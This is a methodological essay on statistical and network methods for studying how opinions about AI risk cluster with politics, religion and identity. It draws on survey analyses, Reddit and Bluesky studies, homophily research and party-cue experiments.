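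To check that this wasn't luck, Boutyline and Vaisey drew 1,000 new samples from the same respondents, and the liberal–conservative label was the most central belief in all of them. It usually remained the most central when they removed a random dozen of the other beliefs. When they removed the label itself, no other belief was consistently the most central.

They also compared 44 social groups, divided by characteristics such as income, religion and education. In a typical comparison, only about 1% of the correlations significant in both groups had opposite signs. The groups differed in how tightly their opinions were connected, but hardly at all in which opinions went together. This somewhat eases the worry that opposite patterns in different groups cancel out, at least for American party politics in 2000. The finding may not carry over to opinions about AI, which are newer and which no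 party had taught the public to connect with other views.

The label's central position fits the shared-identity explanation, but it doesn't prove that the label came first. A person who notices that most of her opinions are conservative may start to call herself a conservative, and a label that summarises many opinions will correlate with all of them. Boutyline and Vaisey acknowledge that one survey can't settle this, and rely on other studies for the direction of influence. The results also depend on which questions the survey includes. Without a question about how strongly people identify with LessWrong, for example, the data can't show whether that identification is central.

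*ResIN*, which proposes a rival method, objects that belief network analysis keeps many assumptions of the hidden-variable methods it was meant to replace. For example, using one correlation for each pair of beliefs assumes a straight-line relationship, so the network would miss a view shared by the people most and least worried about AI but not by people in between.

Some network studies keep only correlations above a cutoff. Field, for example, drew links between experts' answers only where the correlation was at least 0.25. In his sample of 111, when the measured correlation is 0.25, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.42. Correlations just above and just below the cutoff are therefore practically the same, even though only those above it appear as links. Resampling the respondents, as Boutyline and Vaisey did, shows which features of a network are robust to this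 uncertainty.

Other networks use partial correlations, so that a line between two opinions means they remain linked after the researcher holds every other answer constant. A computer gets all of these at once by inverting the correlation matrix. If K is the inverse, the partial correlation between answers j and k is

−K(jk) / √(K(jj) × K(kk))

A related model handles yes-or-no answers. *Nuclear energy acceptance in Poland* used it to put left–right politics into the same network as beliefs about nuclear power, for example that it is safe or a good investment. A similar study of AI could show whether a political view connects directly to fear of extinction or only through other opinions about technology. The warning about common effects matters more here because the model estimates the link between each pair of answers while controlling for all the others, including any that should not be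 controlled for.

### People who organise their opinions alike

Nora and Paul disagree about almost everything, but they may still agree about which opinions go together. Relational class analysis, which the sociologist Amir Goldberg introduced in 2011, looks for groups of people who share such a pattern. It compares rows of the table to find people whose answers are organized in a similar way, whereas earlier methods compared columns to find questions that go together.

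Suppose Nora, Paul and a third member, Rosa, rate four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Nora | Paul | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause human extinction | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| My country should admit more immigrants | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cryonics is a waste of money | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Religion is important in my life | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Each of Paul's answers is 6 minus Nora's, so the correlation between their two columns of answers is −1. They have the same pattern, reversed. Rosa gives exactly the same answers as Nora about extinction and religion, but her correlation with Nora is only 0.1, because she combines fear of AI with opposition to immigration and contempt for cryonics. A method that grouped people by their opinions would put Rosa closer to Nora than Paul is. A method that groups them by pattern puts Nora with Paul. (Four answers are far too few for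 a real analysis.)

Goldberg used a measure called relationality instead of correlation. It takes the differences between each person's own answers and compares them with the same differences for someone else. Boutyline (2017), in *Improving the Measurement of Shared Cultural Schemas with Correlational Class Analysis*, showed that this can go wrong on Goldberg's own introductory example, about musical taste. Three invented listeners share a pattern, but the third reverses the likes and dislikes and has stronger feelings. A fourth has an unrelated pattern. The third listener's relationality with the first two is only about 0.3, not far above the fourth's score of 0.2. If the sign is ignored, the correlation is 1 among the first three and 0.25 between them and the fourth.

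Boutyline's version, correlational class analysis, therefore calculates the correlation between every two people's answers, ignores whether it is positive or negative, and divides the resulting network into groups of people whose answers are strongly correlated. He tested both versions on 10,000 simulated surveys in which he knew each person's true group. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect sorting, correlational class analysis had a median accuracy of 0.87. The older method's median was 0.74 in the first half of the simulations and 0.67 in the second, where the share of people with a reversed pattern varied. Boutyline based most of these tests on his own definition of a shared pattern, but his method also did better in further simulations that didn't fit that definition.

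The choice of method also changed the results for real respondents. In a 1993 American survey of musical taste, relational class analysis found three groups and correlational class analysis found four. Two groups were much the same under both methods. The third group from relational class analysis divided highbrow from lowbrow music. In its place, correlational class analysis found one group organised around country music and another around heavy metal.

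Cuerno, Galaz-García and colleagues (2024) argue in *Finding patterns of meaning* that both methods have trouble with agree-or-disagree questions. Suppose one person somewhat agrees with two statements and somewhat disagrees with a third, while another somewhat agrees with the first two and strongly agrees with the third. Although only the first person disagrees with anything, the correlation between their answers is −1, because the first person's last answer is below her average and the second person's is above his. Correlational class analysis therefore treats them as sharing a pattern. It also can't place anyone who gives the same answer to every question, because those answers have no variation to correlate.

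Cuerno and colleagues' alternative, bipolar class analysis, ignores how strongly people agree and checks only whether two people move between agreement and disagreement on the same pairs of questions. In a simulation built around the problem, it found the right number of groups 93% of the time, while the older methods never did. Its advantage was much smaller on more varied data. When Cuerno and colleagues reanalysed surveys whose respondents other researchers had already grouped, they got substantially different groups.

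Researchers who claim that a forum contains, say, three ways of organising opinions should check that a different method also finds three, and that three fit the data better than one. These methods always return some grouping, and the step that divides the network may find groups in data that have none. Boutyline and Vaisey re-examined three groups that relational class analysis had found in the 2000 election survey, and a model with a single group did better on two standard measures of fit.

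Comparing rows is useful for studying AI risk because it could separate people like Nora from people like Rosa. If the forum contained equal numbers of both, fear of extinction might not correlate with views on immigration overall, even though it would help predict those views within each group. The method would not explain why Nora and Paul share a pattern. They may both have learned which side holds which view, or noticed the same logical connections but started from opposite premises.

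### Why a good fit does not identify a cause

A hidden factor exactly reproduced the six correlations in the invented matrix of four opinions. A network in which the opinions influence one another can also reproduce them exactly, but it needs a tie between every pair. These ties range from a partial correlation of 0.07 between atheism and immigration to 0.34 between extinction and cryonics. Researchers therefore couldn't tell the two models apart using a survey that measured only these correlations.

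Research on mental illness has the same problem. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) gives the example of depression, which psychologists traditionally treat as a hidden condition that causes lost energy, bad sleep and low self-esteem. In a network model, the symptoms cause one another without a hidden condition. Bad sleep drains energy, which lowers self-esteem, which leads to brooding and more bad sleep. For yes-or-no symptoms, one class of hidden-factor models and one class of network models give exactly the same probability for every pattern of answers.

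*A complex network framework to model cognition* (2018) simulated 5,000 individuals whose traits strengthened one another, with no hidden factor. A one-factor model still described the results well when the ties between traits were random, and a model with one factor per clump fitted when the ties formed several clumps. Two factors found in opinions about AI could therefore come from two hidden causes, or from two groups of opinions, each made up of opinions that reinforce one another.

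*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) shows that three models of yes-or-no answers are mathematically equivalent, although each explains the correlations by a different cause. In the first, the answers influence one another. In the second, they have a hidden common cause. In the third, they have a common effect, and the correlations appear because everyone in the data shows that effect. This is a selection effect, as when all the respondents come from a forum that people join because of what they already believe. The hidden common cause could be a shared premise or a shared identity, so even if a researcher could rule out the other two models, that would not separate these two explanations.

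The models do make different predictions about what would happen if one opinion changed. Suppose a technical discovery convinced Nora that AI will be easy to control, and had no bearing on anything else. She should also become a little less keen on cryonics if her opinions influence one another, but her view of cryonics should stay the same if they only share a hidden cause. Converse's second sense of constraint refers to this effect of changing one opinion on the others, which a single survey doesn't measure.

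Researchers can use the two kinds of model together. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026) describes hidden-variable models as focusing on the variance that all the answers share, and network models as isolating what is unique to each pair. *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* (2016) describes combining them by first removing the effect of common causes and then looking for ties in what remains. If extinction and immigration correlated at 0.35 in the example and the factor accounted for only 0.21, the other 0.14 would still need explaining. A researcher could then look for something that connects that particular pair, such as a single popular essay that discussed both.

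### Testing many correlations

A table of 40 survey questions has 780 pairwise correlations. If none of them were real, about 39 would still have p-values below the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. Dividing the cutoff by the number of tests, as in the discussion of Alexander's calibration analysis, would lower it to about 0.00006.

In Travis M.'s survey, the number of tests counted determines whether one of the two links with conservatism passes a correction for multiple tests. Conservatism was correlated with concern about inequality (p < 0.001) and concern about bias (p = 0.002). Both results pass the corrected cutoff for sixteen tests, which is 0.003. But Travis M. compared each of the sixteen concerns with twelve characteristics, which makes 192 tests and lowers the cutoff to 0.00026. The result for bias fails at that cutoff, while the result for inequality still passes, since a correlation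 of −0.22 among 403 people has a p-value of about 0.00001.

That correction is probably too strict here, because some of the twelve characteristics overlap. Travis M. also listed only correlations above 0.15, and chance alone would produce one that large in only about one of every 400 unrelated pairs. Across 192 pairs, that would give about 0.5 false results on average, compared with nearly ten under the ordinary cutoff.

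The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false results among those a researcher reports. The researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place k with 0.05 × k / m, where m is the number of tests. Suppose the four smallest of twenty p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four places are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the researcher keeps the first three results. Dividing the cutoff by twenty would have set the limit at 0.0025 for every test and kept only the first. That stricter method is better suited to claiming that a particular link exists than to searching for possible links, where Benjamini-Hochberg is the better choice.

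Neither method accounts for the tests that a researcher considered but never ran. She may have tried several ways of scoring fear of extinction, dropped respondents who answered too fast, or added age as a control after seeing the first result. Writing down the questions, scoring and controls before opening the data removes most of this freedom.

A more direct check is to test findings on data that weren't used to find them. A researcher with only one year of answers can split the survey at random, explore the first half and test her findings in the second. If she tried 100 opinions that have nothing to do with fear of extinction, about five would look significant in the first half. Each of these has a 2.5% chance of being significant again in the same direction, so about one such search in eight would end with a false result. The same check works for factors, types and groups. If four types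 appear in one half of the sample and a different four in the other, neither set is reliable enough to name.

Even real correlations tend to shrink on the second test. Among 400 people, a measured correlation must exceed about 0.10 to be significant, so if the true value is 0.06, the study will either miss it or overestimate it by more than half. The second half of the sample doesn't have this bias, as long as the researcher reports the result either way. But both halves come from the same survey, so a correlation created by selection into the survey will replicate as easily as a real one.

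### How many people a survey needs

The power of a study is the chance that it will find a significant result if the true correlation has a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of people needed is approximately

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For weak correlations artanh r is almost equal to r, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people.

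Detecting a correlation of 0.10 requires about 783 people, and detecting one of 0.06 requires about 2,180. Alexander's reported link between calibration and support for immigration was based on about half that many respondents. Even if that link is real and as strong as he reported, a survey of that size would detect it only about half the time. Correcting for twenty tests, with a cutoff of 0.0025, raises the number of people needed to detect a correlation of 0.10 from 783 to about 1,490.

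The same formula, turned round, gives the weakest correlation that each survey could detect with 80% power if everyone answered both questions:

| Survey | Respondents | Weakest detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Field's survey of AI experts | 111 | 0.26 |
| LessWrong census, 2024 | 279 | 0.17 |
| Travis M. | 403 | 0.14 |
| LessWrong census, 2023 | 558 | 0.12 |
| Astral Codex Ten public file, 2025 | about 5,500 | 0.04 |

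Only the Astral Codex Ten file is large enough to look for the weak correlations that shared reasoning might produce. Analyses of the other files could detect a correlation as strong as the one between answers on illegal immigration and gun control (−0.385), but could easily miss one of 0.10.

For the same reason, a result that isn't significant doesn't show that two opinions are unrelated. If fear of superintelligence and conservatism had a measured correlation of zero among Travis M.'s 403 respondents, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.10. With 5,500 respondents, the range would be only −0.03 to 0.03.

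## Posts, networks and repeated surveys over time

A survey that questions people once records their opinions on a single day. It can't show whom they argue with, which other forums they visit, or whether they wanted more immigration before they began to fear AI. Dated public posts show who wrote where and who replied to whom, and repeated surveys of the same people can show which opinion changed first. But posts leave out people who only read, and those who do write seldom give a probability of extinction.

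### Hostility between the camps on Reddit

If people take up their group's opinions partly because they dislike a rival group, some of that dislike should show in what they write. *Anti-AI in the Wild* looked for it in 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026. Removing deleted, empty and very short posts left about 335,600. A language model then classified each of these as toxic or not, where toxic meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. It also classified the toxic posts by what they mainly attacked.

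In the 21 subreddits devoted to opposing, defending or debating AI, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the four general ones. The targets differed as well:

| Subreddits | Toxic posts | Frequent targets of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | People who oppose AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | People who support AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
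| General | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Toxic posts in general subreddits mostly target a chatbot or the company that made it, while those in subreddits with a declared side often target other people. The anti-AI figure comes largely from the three biggest anti-AI subreddits, however. In r/clankers, whose name is an insult for AI systems, 84.1% of toxic posts attacked the systems themselves. Toxicity also varied so much between subreddits that the differences between pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities could be due to chance. Human annotators disagreed with about 27% of the model's "toxic" labels in a test sample, but the gap between the devoted and the general subreddits remained after correction for such errors.

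So there are rival groups that know and dislike each other, which alliance theory requires as a starting point. But the researchers did not record anyone's views on immigration or religion, and several of the largest subreddits, such as r/DefendingAIArt and r/ArtistHate, are about art rather than extinction. An illustrator could support any party and still insult people for using image generators.

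### Placing communities on a political axis

Researchers can learn something about a community's politics from the other places its members comment. Waller and Anderson (2020), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, did this with 5.1 billion Reddit comments from 2005 to 2018. They adapted a program that gives words similar coordinates if they appear in similar contexts, treating each of the 10,006 largest subreddits as a word and the people who comment there as its contexts. The calculation is closely related to a measure of how much more often user u comments in community c than chance would predict:

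PMI(c, u) = log [P(c, u) / (P(c) × P(u))]

If Nora writes one in a million Reddit comments but one in ten thousand comments in a particular subreddit, the ratio inside the brackets is 100. The program places two subreddits close together when similar people are over-represented in both, even if the subreddits discuss different things. It describes each subreddit's position with 150 numbers.

To find a left–right axis in those 150 dimensions, Waller and Anderson took two subreddits that differ in politics but in little else, r/democrats and r/Conservative, and subtracted one's position from the other's. They then included the nine pairs with the most similar differences, such as the question-and-answer subreddits for supporters of Hillary Clinton and of Donald Trump, and averaged all ten differences. A community's partisan score is how far it lies along the resulting direction.

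The scores correlated strongly with the stated affiliation of openly partisan communities (r = 0.92). For subreddits about cities, they correlated less strongly with the city's vote in the 2016 presidential election (r = 0.39). The scores measure shared membership, not political content, so a subreddit for lesbian gamers, for example, scores well to the left even though it isn't particularly political.

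Applying the method to today's AI communities would require a new map, because r/antiai had its first post in March 2025. *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023) extended the original map to June 2022 for a study of talk about universal basic income, but that is still five months before ChatGPT came out. In *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025), Chu, Gerard and colleagues built a newer map to study subreddits about AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. These communities were younger and more male than those about human relationships. The map placed them on axes for age, gender and ways of coping with distress, but not on a political one. Nobody seems to have published partisan scores for the pro-AI and anti-AI subreddits.

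If someone scored the anti-AI subreddits using Waller and Anderson's method and they all fell on the left, that would be good evidence that opposition to AI and left-wing politics attract the same people. It wouldn't show that the most worried members of any one subreddit are further left than the rest, because each subreddit gets a single score. Waller and Anderson also used one score for the whole period, which would be a bad assumption for a subreddit whose members changed as AI became a political issue.

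Classifying individual users avoids the first problem. *The Role of Partisan Culture in Mental Health Language Online* (2025) did this by identifying people who had posted in 193 partisan subreddits, then examining how they wrote about mental health elsewhere on Reddit. A similar study could find people who had posted in partisan subreddits before they mentioned AI, and examine what they wrote about extinction. The post dates would show which interest came first. But the study would miss people who never discuss politics on Reddit or do so from a second account.

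The choice of platform also matters. *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025) found little polarization over AI among Bluesky users, many of whom took a neutral position. It also found that the user base was politically homogeneous, and suggested that people who disagree about politics increasingly use different platforms. If so, Bluesky has few conservatives to compare with other users, and this restriction of range could hide a real link between politics and views on AI. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) mapped who follows whom within seventeen communities on the site, including 588 anti-AI activists and 1,826 accounts in AI research. Each community was well connected, so its members have plenty of opportunity to influence one another, whether or not they do.

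### Who writes papers with whom

Academic papers record cooperation between the AI safety and AI ethics camps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted safety and ethics keywords in each paper and called a paper "pure" if all its keywords came from one side. They scored authors from their papers in the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

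They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. But part of this result follows from the definitions. A pure safety author has written only pure safety papers, and a pure ethics author only pure ethics papers, so the two can never have written a paper together. Shuffling the labels removes this constraint, so the shuffled network is a poor baseline for how much separation to expect.

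The other measures suggest a milder divide. Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of at most five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, but the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of that concentration is a general feature of the network. 51% of the authors in the network counted as mixed because their work used keywords from both sides.

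*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics. A language model sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Here too the definitions explain some of the gap, because the model was instructed to classify a paper as ethics if it was mainly about harms to people and groups.

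Co-authorship is also weak evidence of shared belief, because people write papers with colleagues down the corridor, with their students and with whoever has the right skills. If two camps rarely work together, each is more likely to develop its own set of opinions, and fewer people in either camp know someone in the other whom they trust. Bristow and colleagues worry about this because they think that people who combine views from both camps help each to understand the other, and that fewer such people remain as opinion sorts into two blocs. Somebody would have to ask the researchers themselves to find out whether the blocs also differ over religion or economic policy.

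### Influence or like-minded company

Suppose researchers have a record of friendships and opinions, and it shows that another member, Sam, came to share Nora's view of immigration a year after she befriended him. She may have persuaded him. But perhaps they became friends because both had just moved to a city with many immigrants, and the move would have changed Sam's mind anyway. Or both may have read the same article on the forum's front page.

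The tendency of similar people to form ties is called homophily. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that researchers who only observe a network generally can't separate homophily from influence without strong assumptions, because unmeasured traits can affect both who forms ties and how they behave. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both have recently been injured, and who then both gain weight because of their injuries. Someone who knew about the friendship and the weight gain, but not the injuries, might conclude that weight gain is contagious.

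Researchers could solve the problem by controlling for every trait that draws people together, but they rarely have data on all of them. Another approach, which is not always reliable, uses one-sided ties. If Nora follows a writer who has never heard of her, influence should run only from the writer to Nora, so her opinions should depend on his more than his depend on hers. Shalizi and Thomas give simple examples in which this asymmetry fails to identify a causal effect.

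They also show that imitation alone can produce a substantial correlation between a lasting trait and a choice that has no natural connection with it. In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?* (2015), DellaPosta, Shi and Macy used this idea to explain why political views go together with tastes and habits. They examined 22,572 pairwise correlations from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and found that demographic characteristics alone could not explain most of the lifestyle differences between liberals and conservatives. They then simulated a population in which people prefer the company of similar people and gradually adopt their companions' views. In the simulation, a very small initial link between ideology and lifestyle grew into a large one.

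A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Imagine a large forum with two equal camps, one that fears extinction from AI and one that doesn't. At first, 52% of the worried camp and 48% of the other want more immigration. In each round, every member asks three random people from their own camp and adopts the majority's answer. If a share p of a camp held the opinion before the round, the share afterwards is

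3p² − 2p³

| Round | Worried camp | Unworried camp | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 52% | 48% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 6 | 72% | 28% | 0.43 |
| 8 | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |

Nobody in this model has an argument about immigration or dislikes the other camp. If the opening figures had been reversed, the worried camp would have ended up against immigration. A survey after the eighth round would find a very strong belief cluster, and a commentator could easily propose a deep reason for it.

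The model also shows how a weak effect could matter. Good calibration could produce a correlation of at most about 0.02, which seemed negligible earlier. In this model, a starting correlation of 0.02 takes only about two more rounds to reach the same result. Shared reasoning could therefore produce a small correlation in one direction, and conversation within the camps could then strengthen it. But real people keep some opinions whatever their friends think, and most have friends in both camps, which slows or stops the process.

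A simulation can show that a process could produce a pattern, but not that it did. Mutz and Rao (2018), in *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes*, used a national survey to confirm that American liberals are more likely to drink lattes, then looked for ordinary reasons. They considered, for example, that lattes are easier to find in cities, cost more than plain coffee and have a feminine image. Each of these could link lattes to politics without people copying their friends. Researchers need to check for similar reasons behind views on AI risk before they use networks to explain them.

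Imitation also makes forum surveys less informative than their size suggests. Suppose 1,000 members form 100 circles of ten friends, and each circle settles by chance on shared answers to two unrelated questions. The survey then contains 100 independent pairs of answers, not 1,000, and the chance error in the correlation is about 0.1 instead of 0.03. A correlation of 0.13 or stronger would appear by chance about one time in five.

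### People who leave

Forums are also difficult to follow over time because the people in them keep changing. In *Brexit Means Brexit*, Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues (2026) studied 871,955 posts and comments from the Brexit subreddit between November 2015 and February 2021, which they divided into 27 periods at major political events. About 70.5% of users appeared in only one period, and fewer than 1% took part in three or more in a row.

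At first sight, users with extreme views seemed slightly more likely to leave. Rizoiu and colleagues traced this to the way they measured extremity. If P, A and N are the numbers of pro-Brexit, anti-Brexit and neutral comments that a user made in a period, their score simplifies to

P / (P + N) − A / (A + N)

Each user's score runs from −1 (strongly against Brexit) to 1 (strongly for it). Someone who wrote a single pro-Brexit comment scores 1, while someone who wrote the same comment along with 99 neutral ones scores 0.01. Occasional users therefore look more extreme, and they are also more likely to leave. Once the researchers controlled for how much people posted and how many others they interacted with, extremity had practically no association with staying, whereas an increase of one standard deviation in activity doubled the odds of returning.

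The users who stayed took a side more often than active users overall (54% compared with 42%), but held it less strongly on average. A study of how their opinions changed would cover only an unusually active minority of users.

The finding that views don't affect who leaves is less secure than the finding that most people leave. Rizoiu and colleagues could count departures directly, but they used a language model to label people's views, and it did this only moderately well. Errors in those labels would tend to hide a real effect. The departure of less active people can also distort a correlation between two opinions. If fear of AI and strong feelings about immigration both make people post more, the people who remain will not be representative in how they combine the two.

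Turnover in AI communities can be even faster. According to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), about half of the daily posts in that subreddit came from people who had never posted there before. The median poster wrote one post, and only 32 of the 89,346 posters wrote more than 50. A researcher using posts rather than comments could therefore track very few people's opinions over time.

A community's average opinion can therefore change even if none of its members change theirs. Reddit's political discussion became much more polarized around the 2016 election, and Waller and Anderson found that the change was 2.17 times as large as it would have been if that year's newcomers had arrived with the previous year's average level of polarization. The newcomers accounted for 38% of political activity. A community's average can also stay stable while its members change. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*,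 the toxicity rate in the devoted subreddits stayed between about 27% and 35% every month from 2024 on, while the number of posts kept growing. Newcomers may have behaved like existing members, or they may have been ruder while existing members became more polite.

*Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) grouped users of r/conspiracy by when they first posted, focusing on the summer of 2019, when the financier Jeffrey Epstein was arrested and then died in jail. It compared people who arrived after each event with core users who had posted before the arrest, and separated newcomers whose first post was about Epstein from those who came for something else. Researchers could do the same with people who joined an AI forum in the month after a famous warning about extinction. If the newcomers already expressed the forum's views on unrelated subjects in their first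 posts, the forum can't have taught them those views.

### Following the same people

A better solution is a panel, a survey that questions the same people several times, ideally starting before they join the group being studied. Future readers of specialist forums are too rare in the general public to find in advance, but some organisations know who is about to join them. For instance, an AI safety fellowship could ask all its applicants about extinction, immigration and religion, then question both accepted and rejected applicants again a year later. The rejected applicants would show how much opinions would have changed anyway because of the news. They aren't a perfect comparison, since the fellowship didn't reject them at random.

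Suppose that 1,000 newcomers to a forum answer a survey when they register, and the correlation between fear of extinction and support for immigration is 0.05. Two years later, the 300 who are still active answer it again, and the correlation among them is 0.20. It could have risen because members changed their minds or because people with other combinations of opinions left. To tell which, the researcher should calculate the original correlation for the same 300 people. If it was already 0.20, they needn't have changed their minds, and the difference came from who left. If it was 0.05, their answers changed after they joined.

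Either influence or reasoning could still explain the change. If members adopt the forum's views as a package, they should move towards the majority even on subjects that nobody there argues about in any depth. If they learn a new way of thinking, their views should change mainly where it applies, and the change in the premise should come first. Repeatedly asking the same members whether they trust long arguments about the future, how strongly they identify with the forum and what they think of extinction could show which changed first.

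Researchers usually test which opinion came first with a cross-lagged model. It uses each person's fear of extinction and view of immigration in the first survey to predict each of those opinions in the second. If earlier views on immigration help predict later fear, but earlier fear doesn't help predict later views on immigration, that suggests the views on immigration came first.

In its simplest form, the model confuses differences between people with changes within them. Suppose Nora is permanently high on both opinions and Paul permanently low on both, and that across everyone these lasting opinions correlate at 0.30. Nobody ever changes, but the survey measures each opinion with a reliability of 0.7. The two opinions then correlate at 0.21 in the data, both within one survey and between the first survey and the second, while each opinion correlates with its own later value at 0.70.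 The model's estimate of the effect of earlier immigration views on later fear is

(0.21 − 0.70 × 0.21) / (1 − 0.21²) ≈ 0.07

The true effect is zero, but Nora's first answer about extinction measured her view imprecisely, so her answer about immigration still adds a little information about that view.

Newer versions deal with this by giving each person her own long-run average on each opinion. If x is how far Nora's fear of extinction lies above her usual level in one survey, and y is the same for her support for immigration, the model for the next survey is

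next x = a × x + b × y + chance

next y = c × y + d × x + chance

Here b and d describe change within a person. A positive d means that when Nora is more frightened than usual, she later favours immigration more than usual. This is close to Converse's second sense of constraint. The permanent difference between Nora and Paul is part of their averages, so it no longer counts as an effect. Estimating the averages requires at least three surveys.

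Even if one opinion changes before another, the first change may not have caused the second. A podcast could persuade Nora about AI in March and about immigration in June, and a researcher using the model would attribute the second change to the first. If the two opinions change within days of each other, surveys a year apart won't show which changed first. Opinions may also change too little to study. Participants in the adversarial collaboration of 2023 changed their estimates only slightly. A panel of newcomers is more promising, because people who have just discovered a subject probably change their minds more than those who have debated it for years.

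### American politics in September 2026

When a political leader takes a new position on AI, it can give researchers a test they could not have arranged. If the leader's supporters soon adopt the position, while opponents don't change their views or move the other way, people are probably taking their opinions from their political side. The dispute over Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on artificial superintelligence, which Donald Trump rejected, looks like an opportunity for such a test.

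Opinion among Trump's supporters could also still shift toward his. In Politico's September poll, most voters on the right saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 44% wanted a pause. If they take their views from the president, both figures should fall in later polls. Support for a pause should probably fall first, because it was a policy that Trump rejected.

The test requires asking the same question shortly before and after the leaders spoke, and no published pair of polls seems to do this. The Politico poll was taken only once. YouGov's two polls about AI ending humanity are three years apart. Fox News asked about AI rules in May and Pew asked about concern in June, but both worded their questions differently from Politico.

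Suppose Politico repeated its question and found that support for a pause had fallen from 44% to 38% on the right and risen from 58% to 59% on the left. The gap between the two sides would have widened by 7 points. Measuring the change in the gap removes the effect of any news that moved both sides equally. But with about 900 people on each side in each poll, chance alone typically moves the measured change in the gap by about 3.3 points, so a 7-point change would only just be distinguishable from noise. If both polls questioned the same people and their two answers correlated at 0.7, the chance error would fall to about 1.8 points.

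A panel could also show who changed their minds. If people follow their party's leaders, those who identify strongly with the party and have heard what the leader said should change most. People who already opposed a pause have nothing to change, and a poll of new respondents can't distinguish them from recent converts. The researcher would also want to know whether the people who changed their minds about AI already held their party's other opinions. If they did, the change would have strengthened the correlation between opinions on AI and immigration, without any new argument about either.

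Other explanations would remain. Leaders may adopt a position because their voters are already moving towards it, so polling voters more than once beforehand would be useful. News about AI can also affect the two sides differently. A report of an AI system breaking into a company's computers might make one side want tighter rules and the other want its own country to build better systems first, regardless of what politicians said. Experimenters can avoid both problems by randomly choosing who learns where a leader stands.

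## Experiments that separate reasoning from identity

A researcher who can't see why Nora changed her mind can instead run an experiment that tries to change people's minds. For example, 1,000 members of her forum could read the same paragraph, which argues that AI could cause human extinction. A computer would randomly choose whether each reader sees the paragraph under the name of a writer the forum admires or of one it dislikes. The two groups would then differ in age, education and earlier opinions only by chance. If the readers who saw the admired name ended up more worried, by more than chance would explain, the name must have made the difference.

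Researchers can also attach the same name to a sound argument and to an obviously flawed one. Readers who respond to reasons should find the sound argument more persuasive, regardless of whose name is on it.

An experiment like this shows that a source cue (information about who holds a position) can change an opinion, but not that cues produced the opinions people already had. It may also miss earlier influence. Most regular readers of LessWrong probably know what Yudkowsky thinks about extinction, so seeing his name on a paragraph would tell them little. Even if his name had no effect, they might have got their views from him years ago. Experimenters therefore learn more from new issues on which nobody has heard the leaders' views.

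### Party labels on a welfare plan

In the classic experiment, *Party Over Policy* (2003), Cohen recruited students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare, and told them the study was about memory for current events. Each student read a news report about an invented state welfare programme. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, with full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. The stringent version paid $250 a month for at most eighteen months, with partial medical insurance and none of the other benefits. Half of the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan. The other half read the reverse.

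The table gives the average support of the 72 students in the analysis, on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

| Plan | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, backed by Democrats | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Stringent, backed by Democrats | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Generous, backed by Republicans | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Stringent, backed by Republicans | 2.55 | 4.86 |

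Changing the party label shifted liberals by 2.3 points and conservatives by 2.8. Changing the plan itself shifted each group by less than half a point on average, and the conservatives, if anything, preferred the generous version. Yet the students said the details of the proposal had influenced them a lot (5.7 out of 7) and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican much less (3.3).

The students did care about welfare policy when they saw no party label. In a second study with 54 liberals, those who saw no label preferred the generous plan to the stringent one (4.75 against 3.31). Those who saw labels preferred a stringent plan backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans (5.00 against 3.20). Cohen found the same reversal in 28 conservatives who compared the two plans side by side. The conservatives who saw labels said they had read as carefully as those who didn't,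 and remembered about as many details, so they hadn't skipped the text.

In Cohen's fourth study, the label changed what people assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought were at stake. Nora's forum could have shaped her premises in the same way, so holding premises constant can hide a group's influence.

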